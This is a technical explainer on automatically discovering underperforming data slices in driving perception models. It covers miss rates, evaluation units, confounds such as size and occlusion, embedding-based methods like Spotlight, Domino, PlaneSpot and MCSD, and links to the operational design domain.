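# Automatic discovery of underperforming data slices in driving perception models

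## Data slices, perception errors and the operational design domain

Slice discovery is the automated search of a model's test results for groups of similar inputs on which the model fails unusually often. In automated driving, the model is typically a neural network that finds objects in camera images, and one such group might be pedestrians half hidden behind parked vans. Nobody has labelled these groups beforehand, so engineers have to work out what the members of each group have in common. They also have to check whether the weakness is real and decide what to do about it. One possible response is to stop the vehicle from driving itself under the conditions where the weakness appears.

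### What a perception model does and how testers score it

A perception model turns raw sensor data into a description of where the lanes run, which objects are present and where they are. The rest of the driving system uses this description to plan. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this task from ordinary image classification, where a network gives one answer per picture. A driving model gives many answers per picture, and some can be right while others are wrong.

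For each object it detects, an object detector outputs a rectangle around the object (the bounding box), a class label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Testers compare the predicted boxes with true boxes drawn by human annotators. The two almost never match exactly, so testers usually measure their overlap with intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the left. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. In most applications, an IoU of 0.5 is enough for a match. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.7 for a detector that finds runways during landing, so the shifted box would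 fail there.

The matching itself follows a fixed procedure. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, sort the predicted boxes by confidence and, starting from the top, pair each one with the true box it overlaps most, provided the IoU reaches 0.5. A pair is a hit (true positive). A predicted box without a partner is a false alarm (false positive), and so is a second box on a pedestrian who already has one. A true box left over at the end is a miss (false negative). Two ratios follow:

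miss rate = misses / (hits + misses)

recall = hits / (hits + misses) = 1 − miss rate

Neither ratio includes false alarms, so a detector could achieve high recall by drawing boxes everywhere. To prevent this, testers discard predictions below a confidence threshold, and the choice of threshold strongly affects the miss rate. In tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, Cascade R-CNN's miss rate rose from 1.2% with no threshold to 10.8% at a threshold of 0.75, while ALFNet's rose from 7.2% to 60.6%. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without its two thresholds.

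False alarms are also harder to sort into groups than misses. When a model falsely detects a pedestrian, there is no real person whose age, posture or position could be used for grouping. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore compared their groups on misses alone.

### Why an average hides concentrated failures

A detector's miss rate on a whole test set is a weighted average of its miss rates on the parts. A group that makes up 2% of the pedestrians can add at most two percentage points to the overall miss rate, even if the detector misses all of them. A detector can therefore have a low overall miss rate and still miss nearly every pedestrian in a rare group.

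Real detectors show this pattern, though less drastically. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on KITTI, a set of German street scenes, and found that it missed 3% of the fully visible pedestrians but 27% of the largely occluded ones. The occluded pedestrians were also farther away on average, so occlusion may not explain the whole gap. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) examined a detector on BDD100K, another driving dataset, where its average error rate on pedestrians was about 5.7%. For one group, which made up 14% of the pedestrians, the estimated error rate was 22%. If both rates are accurate, that group accounts for more than half of the errors. The team had removed small pedestrians before the analysis, which probably lowered the average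 error rate.

The headline figure sometimes excludes the difficult cases. Researchers commonly rank pedestrian detectors on the "reasonable" subset of the CityPersons dataset, which includes only people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists results for ten detectors from 2018 to 2022. The best detector's miss rate, averaged over several false-alarm levels, was 8.7% on the reasonable subset and 32.6% on the heavily occluded pedestrians outside it. The visibility rule also removed people who matter most for safety, including, in one scene, a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car.

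This last example points to a second weakness of averages, which is that they count every pedestrian equally. Feifel and colleagues calculated that a car at 30 km/h needs about 22 metres for an emergency stop, and they treat clearly visible people within that distance as a separate category. Missing a pedestrian there is more serious than missing someone in a distant crowd. Abrecht and colleagues make the same point in terms of risk, which safety engineers usually define as exposure (how often a situation occurs) multiplied by severity (how bad the outcome is). A group's error rate measures neither exposure nor severity.

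### Slices and error slices

A slice, also commonly called a subgroup, is a subset of test samples that share a describable property. The Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives the example of photographs of vintage cars. What counts as one sample, which testers call the evaluation unit, depends on the task. In pedestrian detection it is normally one pedestrian, because a model may detect nine pedestrians in an image and miss a tenth.

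An error slice is a slice on which the model's error rate is clearly above its average. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, give the conventional formal version. A function g assigns each evaluation unit a 1 if it belongs to the slice S and a 0 if it does not, and S is an error slice if

(mean error in S) − (mean error over all units) > τ

where τ is a margin that the tester sets. There is no agreed margin. Gannamaneni and colleagues mostly required one and a half times the average error. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, compare the slice with everything outside it instead of with the total, and this makes a difference for large slices, since a large slice pulls the total towards itself. If half of the pedestrians have a miss rate of 20% and the other half 10%, the total is 15%. The slice is then ten points worse than the rest but only five points worse than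 the average.

A high error rate alone is easy to achieve, since collecting every sample the model got wrong gives a set with an error rate of 100%. The tester learns nothing from this set because, as Gannamaneni and colleagues note, it only returns the failures that the tester already had. The set also provides no rule for deciding whether a pedestrian in new recordings belongs to it, other than running the detector and checking whether it misses that person.

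The rule for membership in a slice must therefore use something besides the error. Stanford AI Lab says a useful slice needs a high error rate and coherence, which is the degree to which its members share one property that people can recognise. Coherence is the harder requirement to meet, and methods differ mainly in where they get the extra information for it. There are two common sources.

Slices can be defined by attributes. An attribute is a named property of a sample with a value, such as time of day = night. With a table of attributes, a slice can be written as a readable rule, such as "male and more than 90% occluded". Camera images don't come with such a table. The Systematic Weakness Detector, the method of Gannamaneni and colleagues, fills it in with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text that can match pictures to descriptions.

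The other source is embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from inputs so that similar inputs lie close together. Errors concentrated in one region of this space suggest a slice, and methods such as Domino search for these regions directly. This requires no attribute table, but similarity depends on the network rather than on the tester's definitions, so a cluster may reflect lighting, background, posture or some mixture that has no name.

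### Conditions chosen in advance and groups nobody listed

The traditional way to find a model's weaknesses is to list conditions that seem difficult, such as rain or night, and measure the model on each. Khoshkdahan and colleagues did this on a large scale, using annotated body joints to sort 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities by leg position, elbow position, direction of view and the visibility of each joint. Across eight detectors, they found worse performance on people seen from the side, with straight elbows or with their legs together. Hidden hips, knees and ankles reduced performance more than a hidden head. The weakness on side views is particularly worrying because a car typically sees a person crossing the road from the side.

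Such a test gives clear results for the conditions on the list, but it cannot find a weakness that nobody thought to include. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine every relevant property of open traffic. In the best-known example, from medicine, models for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays relied on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment, and often failed on patients who did not yet have one. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that datasets often have no label for the drain, so even a tester who measures every labelled condition would miss this slice.

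Eyuboglu and colleagues distinguish three origins of error slices. Some slices are rare in the training data, such as photographs taken at night. In others, the model has learned to use an accompanying feature, such as the drain, that is absent or misleading in the slice. In the third kind, the annotations are unusually poor. This is worth checking for in driving data too, because where annotators had trouble seeing a pedestrian, the ground-truth box may be wrong rather than the prediction.

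An automatic search tests many candidate slices, and a few will look bad by chance. Nine properties with two values each already yield 162 possible slices if a rule may combine up to two properties. This is less of a problem for a tester who checks rain because it was on a list chosen in advance.

Gannamaneni and colleagues defend a compromise between the two approaches. They fix the properties in advance, based on what safety experts consider relevant, and let the algorithm search the combinations. They argue that developers then know which data to collect and safety experts can use the result. They concede that their method will miss a weakness outside the chosen properties, whereas a search of embeddings might catch it. Whether such misses outweigh the benefits depends on how complete the list of properties is, and there is little reason to expect a complete list for open traffic.

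### The operational design domain

Safety experts often start from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to operate. These may concern weather, geography, time of day, or the presence or absence of certain traffic and road features. The wording comes from the engineering standard SAE J3016. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles, uses practically the same definition. It also includes missed detections among the hazards that can arise without a technical fault. The amendment of March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), left the definition unchanged but added a duty, for automated valet parking, to verify the conditions for activation against the ODD.

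An ODD records the conditions in which engineers intended the system to operate, which may differ from those in which the model works. Dario and colleagues use "model scope" for all inputs on which the model is correct, and stress that nobody can draw its border exactly, since this would require the right answer for every possible input. An error slice inside the ODD is a set of inputs that the model was intended to handle but on which it performs poorly. The manufacturer can try to improve the model there, or can exclude the condition from the ODD, so that the system does not drive itself in it.

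Excluding a slice from the ODD requires a condition that people can state and the vehicle can check. Abrecht and colleagues describe the ODD as a coarse, high-level description in human terms, while the network receives pixels. A region in an embedding space therefore cannot be written into the ODD until someone translates it into those terms. Even a plainly worded condition may go unchecked in practice. The ODD for the runway detector of Dario and colleagues required clear daylight, good weather and a certain aircraft position, but their data contained no weather information, so their monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude.

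### Three questions about a discovered slice

Whether slice discovery can inform decisions about the ODD depends on three conditions. First, the slices must be stable, meaning that the same slice returns with another random seed, embedding, data sample or model version. Second, people must interpret the slices correctly. Someone looking at twenty pictures might label the slice "dark clothing" and overlook that all twenty people were standing behind something. Third, a slice can become an exclusion from the ODD only if the vehicle can recognise the condition while driving, without knowing which pedestrians it has missed.

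An invented pedestrian detector will make the individual steps concrete. Its testers have recorded a number of drives, each a continuous trip with the test vehicle, and annotators have marked 20,000 pedestrians in the images. With both thresholds held fixed, the invented detector finds 18,000 of them and misses 2,000, a miss rate of 10%. The testers divide the data into two parts, and for simplicity the numbers come out even:

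| Part of the invented test data | Pedestrians | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery half | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Confirmation half | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Total | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |

The search for slices may use all the data in the discovery half. Testers do not look at the confirmation half until they have written down exactly which slice they want to check, so that if a slice looked bad by chance, the same data can't also confirm it.

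The testers assign whole drives to one half or the other. If they split single images at random, the same man behind the same van could appear in both halves a fraction of a second apart, and the confirmation would count one event twice. Abrecht and colleagues call this leakage between datasets. Dario and colleagues avoided it similarly by keeping all images of each runway together, with 22 runways for training and 5 for validation. Splitting by drive can still leave connections between the halves, because two drives may pass through the same neighbourhood. Repeated use of the confirmation half is also a risk, because each time the testers consult it and then adjust the slice, some information about it leaks into their choices.

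## Recording errors and choosing how to represent them

A slice discovery method searches a table of test results, so it can only find patterns that the table contains. Before searching, testers decide what each row represents, which errors to include and how to describe each row in numbers. A poor choice can prevent any later algorithm from finding a weakness.

### What one row stands for

Zhang and colleagues list four possible evaluation units: a true object that the model missed, a predicted box with no object behind it, a region where the prediction and the truth disagree, and a whole image. They also include the cases the model got right, because a slice has no error rate without them. Each unit has its own way of calculating that rate:

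| Evaluation unit | What counts as an error | Error measure |
|---|---|---|
| One true pedestrian | No predicted box matches the person | Misses / all true pedestrians |
| One predicted box | No true pedestrian matches the box | False alarms / all predicted boxes |
| One overlapping pair of boxes | The boxes overlap poorly | Average of 1 − IoU |
| One image | The image contains at least one error | Failed images / all images |

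If testers record only misses and false alarms, a badly placed box that narrowly fails the IoU threshold counts as two errors, a false alarm for the box and a miss for the pedestrian it should have matched. *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for analysing detection errors, instead sorts them into six types: wrong class, poor position, both together, duplicate box, box on the background, and missed object. The six counts do not add up to one total because, according to the definitions in *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026), the "missed" type counts true objects, while the other five count predictions.

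An error type describes what a mistake looks like and may not indicate its cause. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of why detectors miss objects, found that most of the errors TIDE classifies as poor position came from the part of the detector that assigns classes. An engineer who relied only on the error type would try to fix the part that places the boxes.

### How counting per image hides local failures

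Counting errors per image is convenient because most slice discovery methods were originally meant for image classification, but it distorts the results for detectors. If a detector misses 10% of pedestrians and the misses are independent, an image with one pedestrian has a 10% chance of containing a miss, and an image with ten has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A search over images would therefore report crowds as an error slice, even though each person in a crowd is no harder to detect than a person alone.

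Counting errors per image can also hide a group that the detector often misses, which is the more dangerous problem. Suppose the detector misses one of the ten pedestrians 40% of the time because of the group they belong to, and each of the others 10% of the time. The detector is four times as likely to miss this pedestrian as any of the others, but the probability that the image fails rises only from 65% to 1 − 0.6 × 0.9⁹, or about 77%.

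Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by testing one hypothesis, "faces partially hidden by objects", on individual faces and on whole images, with the same language model and vision-language model. Precision@10, the share of the ten best-matching samples that belong to the slice, was 0.80 for individual faces and 0.60 for whole images. The trend statistic, which measures how steeply the error rises as samples fit the hypothesis better, was 1.32 per face and 0.84 per image. The researchers attribute the lower image-level scores to correct predictions elsewhere in the image, which dilute the local failure. One hypothesis about faces is weak evidence for driving, but the result agrees with the calculation above.

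In driving data, the choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, ran a small detector on 1,000 frames and picked 200 of them with a risk score, which adds up weights for conditions such as night, small pedestrians and people close to vehicles. Compared with 200 random frames, the selected frames had a lower miss rate per pedestrian (87.3% against 95.5%) but were far more likely to contain a critical failure (98.5% against 34.0%).

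The definition of a critical failure explains much of the second difference. A frame counts only if the detector misses someone in it and the frame meets at least one risk condition. Since 634 of the 1,000 frames met none, critical failures would be expected to make up at most about 37% of a random sample, even if the detector missed someone in every frame. Several conditions also depend on the detector's predictions. If it finds nobody in a frame, the frame cannot receive the label "small pedestrian", even if it contains small pedestrians. Hüger acknowledges this dependence. Testers can avoid it by taking the size and position of a missed person from the annotation.

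A whole image is still the right unit when the cause of an error, such as a dirty lens or low sun, affects the whole picture. For the invented detector, the testers use one row per annotated pedestrian, which gives 20,000 rows. They also record the image and drive in each row so that they can regroup the data later.

### Separate searches for misses and false alarms

A miss is always an annotated pedestrian that the detector failed to find, but almost anything can cause a false alarm, such as a bollard, a poster or a coat on a hook. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore search only for misses. To cover false alarms, their list of properties would have to describe most other objects that might appear in a scene, and parts of those objects.

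Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024) faced the same limit in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*. They studied six pedestrian detectors, three using cameras and three using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They knew each missed pedestrian's posture, speed and degree of occlusion, but for a false alarm they knew only the predicted box's distance, size and orientation, plus general conditions such as the weather. They therefore analysed the two kinds of error separately.

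Some methods do handle both misses and false alarms. GH-ESD (Zhang and colleagues) reached a Precision@10 of 0.79 for misses and 0.64 for false alarms, so false alarms were harder for it as well. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) groups misses and false alarms in a single search, so one group can mix errors with different causes. For example, one of its groups contains a car detector's errors at airports. The false alarms arose mainly because the detector mistook trucks and aeroplanes for cars, and the misses because trucks and luggage carts hid real cars. An engineer would need different training data to fix each problem.

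Testers can make false alarms easier to handle by first sorting them into types. *Unsupervised 3D Perception with 2D Vision-Language Distillation for Autonomous Driving* (2023) separates misplaced boxes, confusion with another type of object and confusion with the background. When the detector mistakes an annotated cyclist for a pedestrian, there is again a true object to describe. Feifel and colleagues instead sort by consequence, and consider a second box on a real pedestrian, or a box of the wrong size, less disruptive than a "ghost detection" with no pedestrian nearby. Some apparent false alarms are annotation errors. One of the engineers who tried VISLIX noticed that the detector had found a car that the annotators had missed.

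Object classes also need separate searches. Otherwise, a search may find only that skis are harder to recognise than trains. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) ran each algorithm only on images that contained the same kind of object, so that every slice described a group of images in which the model failed to recognise that object.

### Size, distance and occlusion

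Even with one class and one type of error, a few familiar factors tend to dominate. Kuznietsov and colleagues found that distance, apparent size and occlusion had the strongest influence on the misses of all three camera detectors. An unrestricted search will therefore tend to return small, distant and partly hidden pedestrians first, a result testers could have predicted without the search.

Gannamaneni and colleagues remove pedestrians whose boxes cover few pixels before searching. They give three reasons. Neither people nor an image-text model can reliably judge age or clothing in a small, pixelated picture. Pedestrians who appear small are probably farther away, so the car has more time to brake. And size can be so closely linked to errors that it hides less obvious weaknesses. They keep size as a property with ten levels for the remaining pedestrians, so the search can still find an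 effect of size among them.

The argument about braking depends on speed. Feifel and colleagues calculated a stopping distance of 22 metres at 30 km/h, and a person 1.7 metres tall appears about 190 pixels high at that distance. Their formula, which assumes poor grip, gives about 45 metres at 50 km/h, and the same person is only about 93 pixels high at that distance. A size threshold that is harmless on a residential street may therefore remove relevant pedestrians on a faster road.

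A filter on box area can also remove nearby people. If annotators draw the box only around the visible part of the body, someone standing behind a parked van has a small box at any distance. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge this exception. The filter also removes more children than adults at the same distance, because children's boxes tend to be smaller. This discards some of the evidence that detectors miss children more often. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors on four datasets and found significantly higher miss rates for children than for adults in 30 of the 32 combinations, with an average difference of 20.14%.

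The alternative is to keep everyone and compare pedestrians of similar size. *Underwater Object Detection in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a ready-made scheme from an older analysis tool, which divides the objects of each class into five bands: the smallest 10%, the next 20%, the middle 40%, the next 20% and the largest 10%. Testers can then calculate how many misses a slice would have if size alone mattered:

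expected misses = sum over all bands of (slice members in the band × miss rate of the band)

Suppose a detector misses 20% of small pedestrians and 5% of large ones, and a slice contains 80 small and 20 large pedestrians. Based on size alone, we would expect 16 + 1 = 17 misses. If the detector misses 17, size is enough to explain the result, even if 17% is well above the detector's average miss rate. If it misses 30, something other than size probably accounts for the other 13.

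Khoshkdahan and colleagues used a simpler check, repeating their analysis of posture and viewing direction on only the pedestrians more than 110 pixels high. Every difference kept its sign, and the average differences changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, so small pedestrians had not caused the effects. Running a search with and without small objects takes little effort and shows how the filter changes the results.

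Comparing within bands also leaves fewer pedestrians in each band, so chance affects the results more. It can hide a real weakness too, because if the van makes the visible box small, adjusting for box size removes part of the van's effect. Distance, or the estimated height of the full body, is a safer basis for the bands.

A record of occlusion needs to include what hides a person as well as the percentage hidden. Feifel and colleagues use annotations that assign every pixel to an object, and distinguish people hidden by scenery or vehicles, by other pedestrians, or by both. A pedestrian behind a van and one in the middle of a crowd may be equally visible, but they call for different measures.

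### Choosing the features

Methods that search embeddings need a network to compute them. The obvious candidate is the model under test, which already computes internal features to make its predictions. These features show which inputs the model represents as similar. Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026) tested how informative they are in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*. They estimated which of a detector's boxes were wrong from its outputs and the box geometry, with and without its internal features. Adding the features improved the estimates in 15 of 16 conditions, which covered everyday photographs and driving scenes. The features helped identify background boxes, duplicates and poorly positioned boxes in all 16 conditions, but helped identify wrong classes in only two.

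Nakaya and colleagues left out missed objects because a miss has no predicted box to take internal features from. This is a serious limitation when searching for missed pedestrians. Testers could use the features at the true box's position, but if the network did not register the person, those features may resemble those of the background. Internal features also change whenever engineers retrain the model. Nakaya and colleagues find this useful for choosing new training images, since the features reflect what the model has learned so far, but it makes the same slice harder to find again in the next version.

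A separate image-text model avoids both problems. It can process any part of an image, whether or not the detector found something there, and its features stay the same when the detector changes. Domino uses such a model, and the link to text later helps describe the slices. However, the model's features may not capture what makes an image difficult for the detector. Nakaya and colleagues warn that errors may go unnoticed in images that an outside network represents as ordinary. In their comparison, choosing training images by outside features did worse than their method in three of four cases and better in one. Choosing training images is also a different task from finding slices, so this result is only weak evidence. Testers have to check separately whether a slice still appears when the network changes.

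They also have to decide which part of the image to embed. If an image contains ten pedestrians, embedding the whole image gives all ten the same embedding, so no search can separate the one the detector missed. Gannamaneni and colleagues crop each pedestrian and pad the crop to a square so that the image-text model doesn't distort the person's proportions. However, a tight crop removes most of the surroundings, which may contain the cause of the error.

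VISLIX combines the object with its surroundings in five steps:

1. Take the box of the object: the true box for a miss, the predicted box for a false alarm.
2. Draw a second region around it that is twice as large.
3. Cut three slightly different pictures from each of the two regions, expanding each side at random by up to 10%.
4. Turn every picture into an embedding with the image encoder of BLIP-2, an image-text model, and average the three embeddings of each region.
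5. Join the two averages into one longer list of numbers.

The averaging makes the result less sensitive to the exact edges of the box. The joining keeps object and surroundings apart. If d is the average for the object and c the average for the larger region, the squared distance between two samples is

‖d₁ − d₂‖² + ‖c₁ − c₂‖²

Two pedestrians who look alike but stand in different places are therefore close in one half and distant in the other. Yan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three barrels that a detector mistook for a car. Only the larger region shows that the barrels are in a motorcycle's sidecar, which probably caused the error.

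The larger region can still be too small. If a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, doubling both sides gives a region 80 pixels wide, which at this scale is about 1.4 metres of street. A parked van would appear as a piece of painted metal. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that small detections may get too little context, which can produce inconsistent slices. They also tested VISLIX on PASCAL, a collection of everyday photographs, so its performance on distant pedestrians in traffic is unknown. A region with a minimum size in metres might suit driving better if the distance is known.

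### Lidar, multiple cameras and video

Research on slice discovery deals almost entirely with single camera images, and lidar appears to have no established method. The study by Kuznietsov and colleagues comes closest, but it measures the influence of factors chosen in advance and does not search for unknown groups. Its results suggest that conclusions about camera detectors do not apply to lidar detectors. The lidar detectors depended less on distance than the camera detectors did and more on posture and speed. They were more likely to miss people who were standing, sitting or lying than people who were moving. Weather had little influence on any detector, but the recordings contained no fog or heavy rain.

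The standard evaluation for nuScenes, the dataset that Kuznietsov and colleagues used, also has a lidar equivalent of the size filter, which drops objects that contain no lidar points. *Far3Det* (2022) found that these make up 15.6% of the annotated objects. About a third of them are not occluded, so a camera might still see them.

Some causes of detection errors are not visible in a camera crop. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) shows two cars side by side in the rain, a white one with a normal number of lidar points and a black one with almost none. An image embedding would capture the colour but not the missing points, so a table of lidar errors should include at least the number of points on each object.

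When cameras have overlapping views, one pedestrian can appear in two images, and testers who count boxes in images would count that person twice. Using boxes in three-dimensional space avoids this. Kuznietsov and colleagues match a predicted box to a true one if their centres are within two metres of each other. In their study, the performance of the one multi-camera detector depended on much the same factors as that of the two single-image detectors.

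Even basic error analysis is at an early stage for video. *TIVE* (2022), a toolbox for models that outline objects and track them through a clip, found few earlier works that identify recognition errors in video. For driving, a sensible unit of analysis would be one pedestrian's whole track, because the order of the misses matters. At ten frames per second, ten misses scattered over a minute may do no harm, but ten in a row mean the car fails to detect the pedestrian for a second, during which it travels about eight metres at 30 km/h.

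## Finding slices by clustering embeddings

Once every pedestrian has an embedding and a result, testers can search the embedding space for regions where misses are common. Search algorithms differ in how they draw a region's border and in whether a sample's own result affects which region it falls into. The second difference can greatly change a slice's apparent error rate.

### Moving a region to where the loss is highest

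The simplest way to look for weaknesses is to sort the samples by loss, a measure of how wrong the model was on each one, but this mostly finds oddities. When d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, sorted the errors of a model that classifies product reviews as positive or negative, almost all of the worst cases were mislabeled reviews. Their method, Spotlight, instead looks for a region of the embedding space where the average loss is high.

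A spotlight has a centre μ and a precision τ, which sets how narrow it is. A sample with embedding xᵢ receives the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

The weight is 1 at the centre, falls with distance and reaches 0 at a radius of 1/√τ. The algorithm chooses the centre and the precision that give the highest weighted average loss:

maximise Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, subject to Σ kᵢ ≥ S

Here ℓᵢ is the loss of sample i, and S is the minimum size of the spotlight. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the quantity being maximised is a weighted miss rate. Without the minimum size, the spotlight could shrink to a single missed pedestrian, giving a miss rate of 100%.

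The search begins with a spotlight that covers the whole dataset. A penalty keeps the total weight above a floor, and the algorithm lowers this floor over 5,000 optimisation steps until it lies just above S. To find another slice, the algorithm reduces each sample's loss in proportion to its weight in the first spotlight, then repeats the search.

The tester has to choose the spotlight size, S. d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data. Small spotlights contained too few images to show a common theme, and large ones contained too many different images, so they settled on 2% for image models. In the discovery half of the invented example, 2% would be a total weight of 200, spread over more than 200 pedestrians because most weights are below 1.

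On a model that predicts gender from photographs of faces, the first five spotlights contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The algorithm had no labels for age, ethnicity or lighting. On three of four datasets, the first spotlight had a higher average loss than any cluster found by ordinary clustering, which ignores the loss. Clustering tended to split a weak region into several pieces. The result for chest X-rays was less convincing, because the groups Spotlight picked out, very high-contrast images and images with a letter "R" at the side, were also easy to spot by sorting.

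d'Eon and colleagues warn that Spotlight can show that a systematic error exists but cannot prove that a model has none. One reason is that it uses the internal features of the model under test. If the model ignores the property that makes some inputs difficult, those inputs may not lie close together.

### Fitting clusters to embeddings and results together

Domino divides the entire dataset into clusters, good and bad, and takes the model's results into account as it does so. Eyuboglu and colleagues compute the embeddings with CLIP, a separate image-text model, and compress them to 128 numbers per image. They then fit a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several clusters. Each cluster has its own size, its own bell-shaped cloud of embeddings, and its own typical mix of true labels and predictions. Fitting the model means finding the clusters that make the observed data most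 probable, by maximising

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

P(Sⱼ) is the share of the data in cluster j. The other three factors are the probabilities of sample i's embedding zᵢ, its true label yᵢ and the model's prediction ŷᵢ if the sample belongs to that cluster.

The exponent γ sets how much weight Domino gives the labels and predictions relative to the embedding. At γ = 0, Domino ignores the labels and predictions and groups images purely by similarity. At a high value, it groups images mainly by label and prediction, so the slices have high error rates but their members may have little in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues use γ = 10. They advise users to lower it when slices look incoherent and to raise it when the model performs normally on them.

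For example, suppose a detector misses 40% of the pedestrians in cluster A and 10% of those in cluster B, and the clusters are equally large. One missed pedestrian has an embedding that is a thousand times more likely under B than under A. The miss multiplies the odds of A by 4^γ. At γ = 1 this is only a factor of 4, so the pedestrian stays in B. At γ = 10 it is about a million, so the pedestrian moves to A. A detected pedestrian with the same embedding would stay in B.

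The exponent is this high to keep the embedding from dominating the clustering, since an embedding consists of many numbers and the result of only one or two. Eyuboglu and colleagues saw this problem when they simply appended the loss to the embedding before clustering, which often failed to find weak slices.

Domino fits 25 clusters, starting from clusters whose members nearly all share one type of result, such as false alarms. It returns the clusters in which predictions and true labels differ most. In a table of annotated pedestrians, every true label is "pedestrian", so this is the same as ranking the clusters by miss rate.

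PlaneSpot, the method that Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, introduced, works on a much simpler map. It takes the internal features of the model under test and compresses them to two dimensions with a neural network that tries to keep similar images close together. After scaling both coordinates to lie between 0 and 1, it adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third:

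R = [s₁, s₂, w · h]

The coordinates s₁ and s₂ give the position on the map, h is the confidence, and the weight w plays a similar role to Domino's γ. PlaneSpot fits a mixture model to these three numbers and chooses the number of clusters with a criterion that penalises unnecessary ones. A detector may give a missed pedestrian no confidence, so testers would first have to define one, for example as the highest confidence of any overlapping box, or 0 if no box overlaps.

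PlaneSpot ranks its clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, which keeps tiny clusters from filling the top of the list. A cluster of 20 pedestrians with 12 misses scores 0.6 × 12 = 7.2. A cluster of 300 with 120 misses scores 0.4 × 120 = 48, so it ranks higher despite its lower miss rate.

### Compactness on a neighbour graph

Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot all look for round or oval clouds of points, but real groups may have other shapes. For example, pictures of pedestrians change gradually from dusk to full darkness, so their embeddings might form a long, curved band. A sphere large enough to cover the band would also include many unrelated pictures.

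Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, therefore replace distance to a centre with links between neighbours. Their method, MCSD, connects every sample to its k nearest neighbours in an embedding space. The compactness of a slice S is

MC(S) = (1/|S|) Σ qᵢⱼ, summed over all i and j in S

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the k nearest neighbours of i, and 0 otherwise. In other words, compactness is the average number of a member's nearest neighbours that also belong to the slice. A long band can score well, because its members need only be close to some others.

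To check the compactness measure, the researchers compared broad groups of portrait photographs with narrower groups inside them, which should be more coherent. Compactness was always higher for the narrower group, as expected. Variance, the usual measure of spread around a centre, should have been lower but was sometimes higher. For example, it was 36.2 for blond people and 39.6 for blond men.

MCSD then searches for a slice with both high loss and high compactness. Each sample gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the algorithm solves

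maximise Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

Here n is the number of samples, α is the largest share of them the slice may contain, and λ sets how much compactness counts. The αn samples with the highest weights form the slice. To find more slices, testers remove these samples and repeat the search.

The formula sets only an upper limit on slice size, but Yu and colleagues prove that the best solution reaches that limit. MCSD therefore returns a slice of the chosen size regardless of the data. With α = 3% and 10,000 pedestrians, it returns 300 people even if only 100 share the weakness, and the other 200 make that weakness harder to identify.

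### Tests on planted slices

Nobody knows all the weaknesses of a real model, so nobody can say how many a search has missed. Researchers get around this by training models with weaknesses they planted themselves. In the post *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues selected portraits so that neckties and glasses usually occurred together, then trained a model to detect neckties. It correctly classified 99.1% of the people without neckties, but only about half of those among them who wore glasses. The team then checked whether Domino would find this group without prior information about it.

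The full benchmark contains 1,235 such cases, of which 984 use everyday photographs or portraits, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use recordings of brain activity. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, while earlier methods identified no more than 23%. They give the improvement as 12 percentage points, which fits these figures if both are rounded.

The main score, Precision@10, uses only the ten best-matching samples. It doesn't show how much of the planted slice the method found, or whether the method estimated the error rate correctly.

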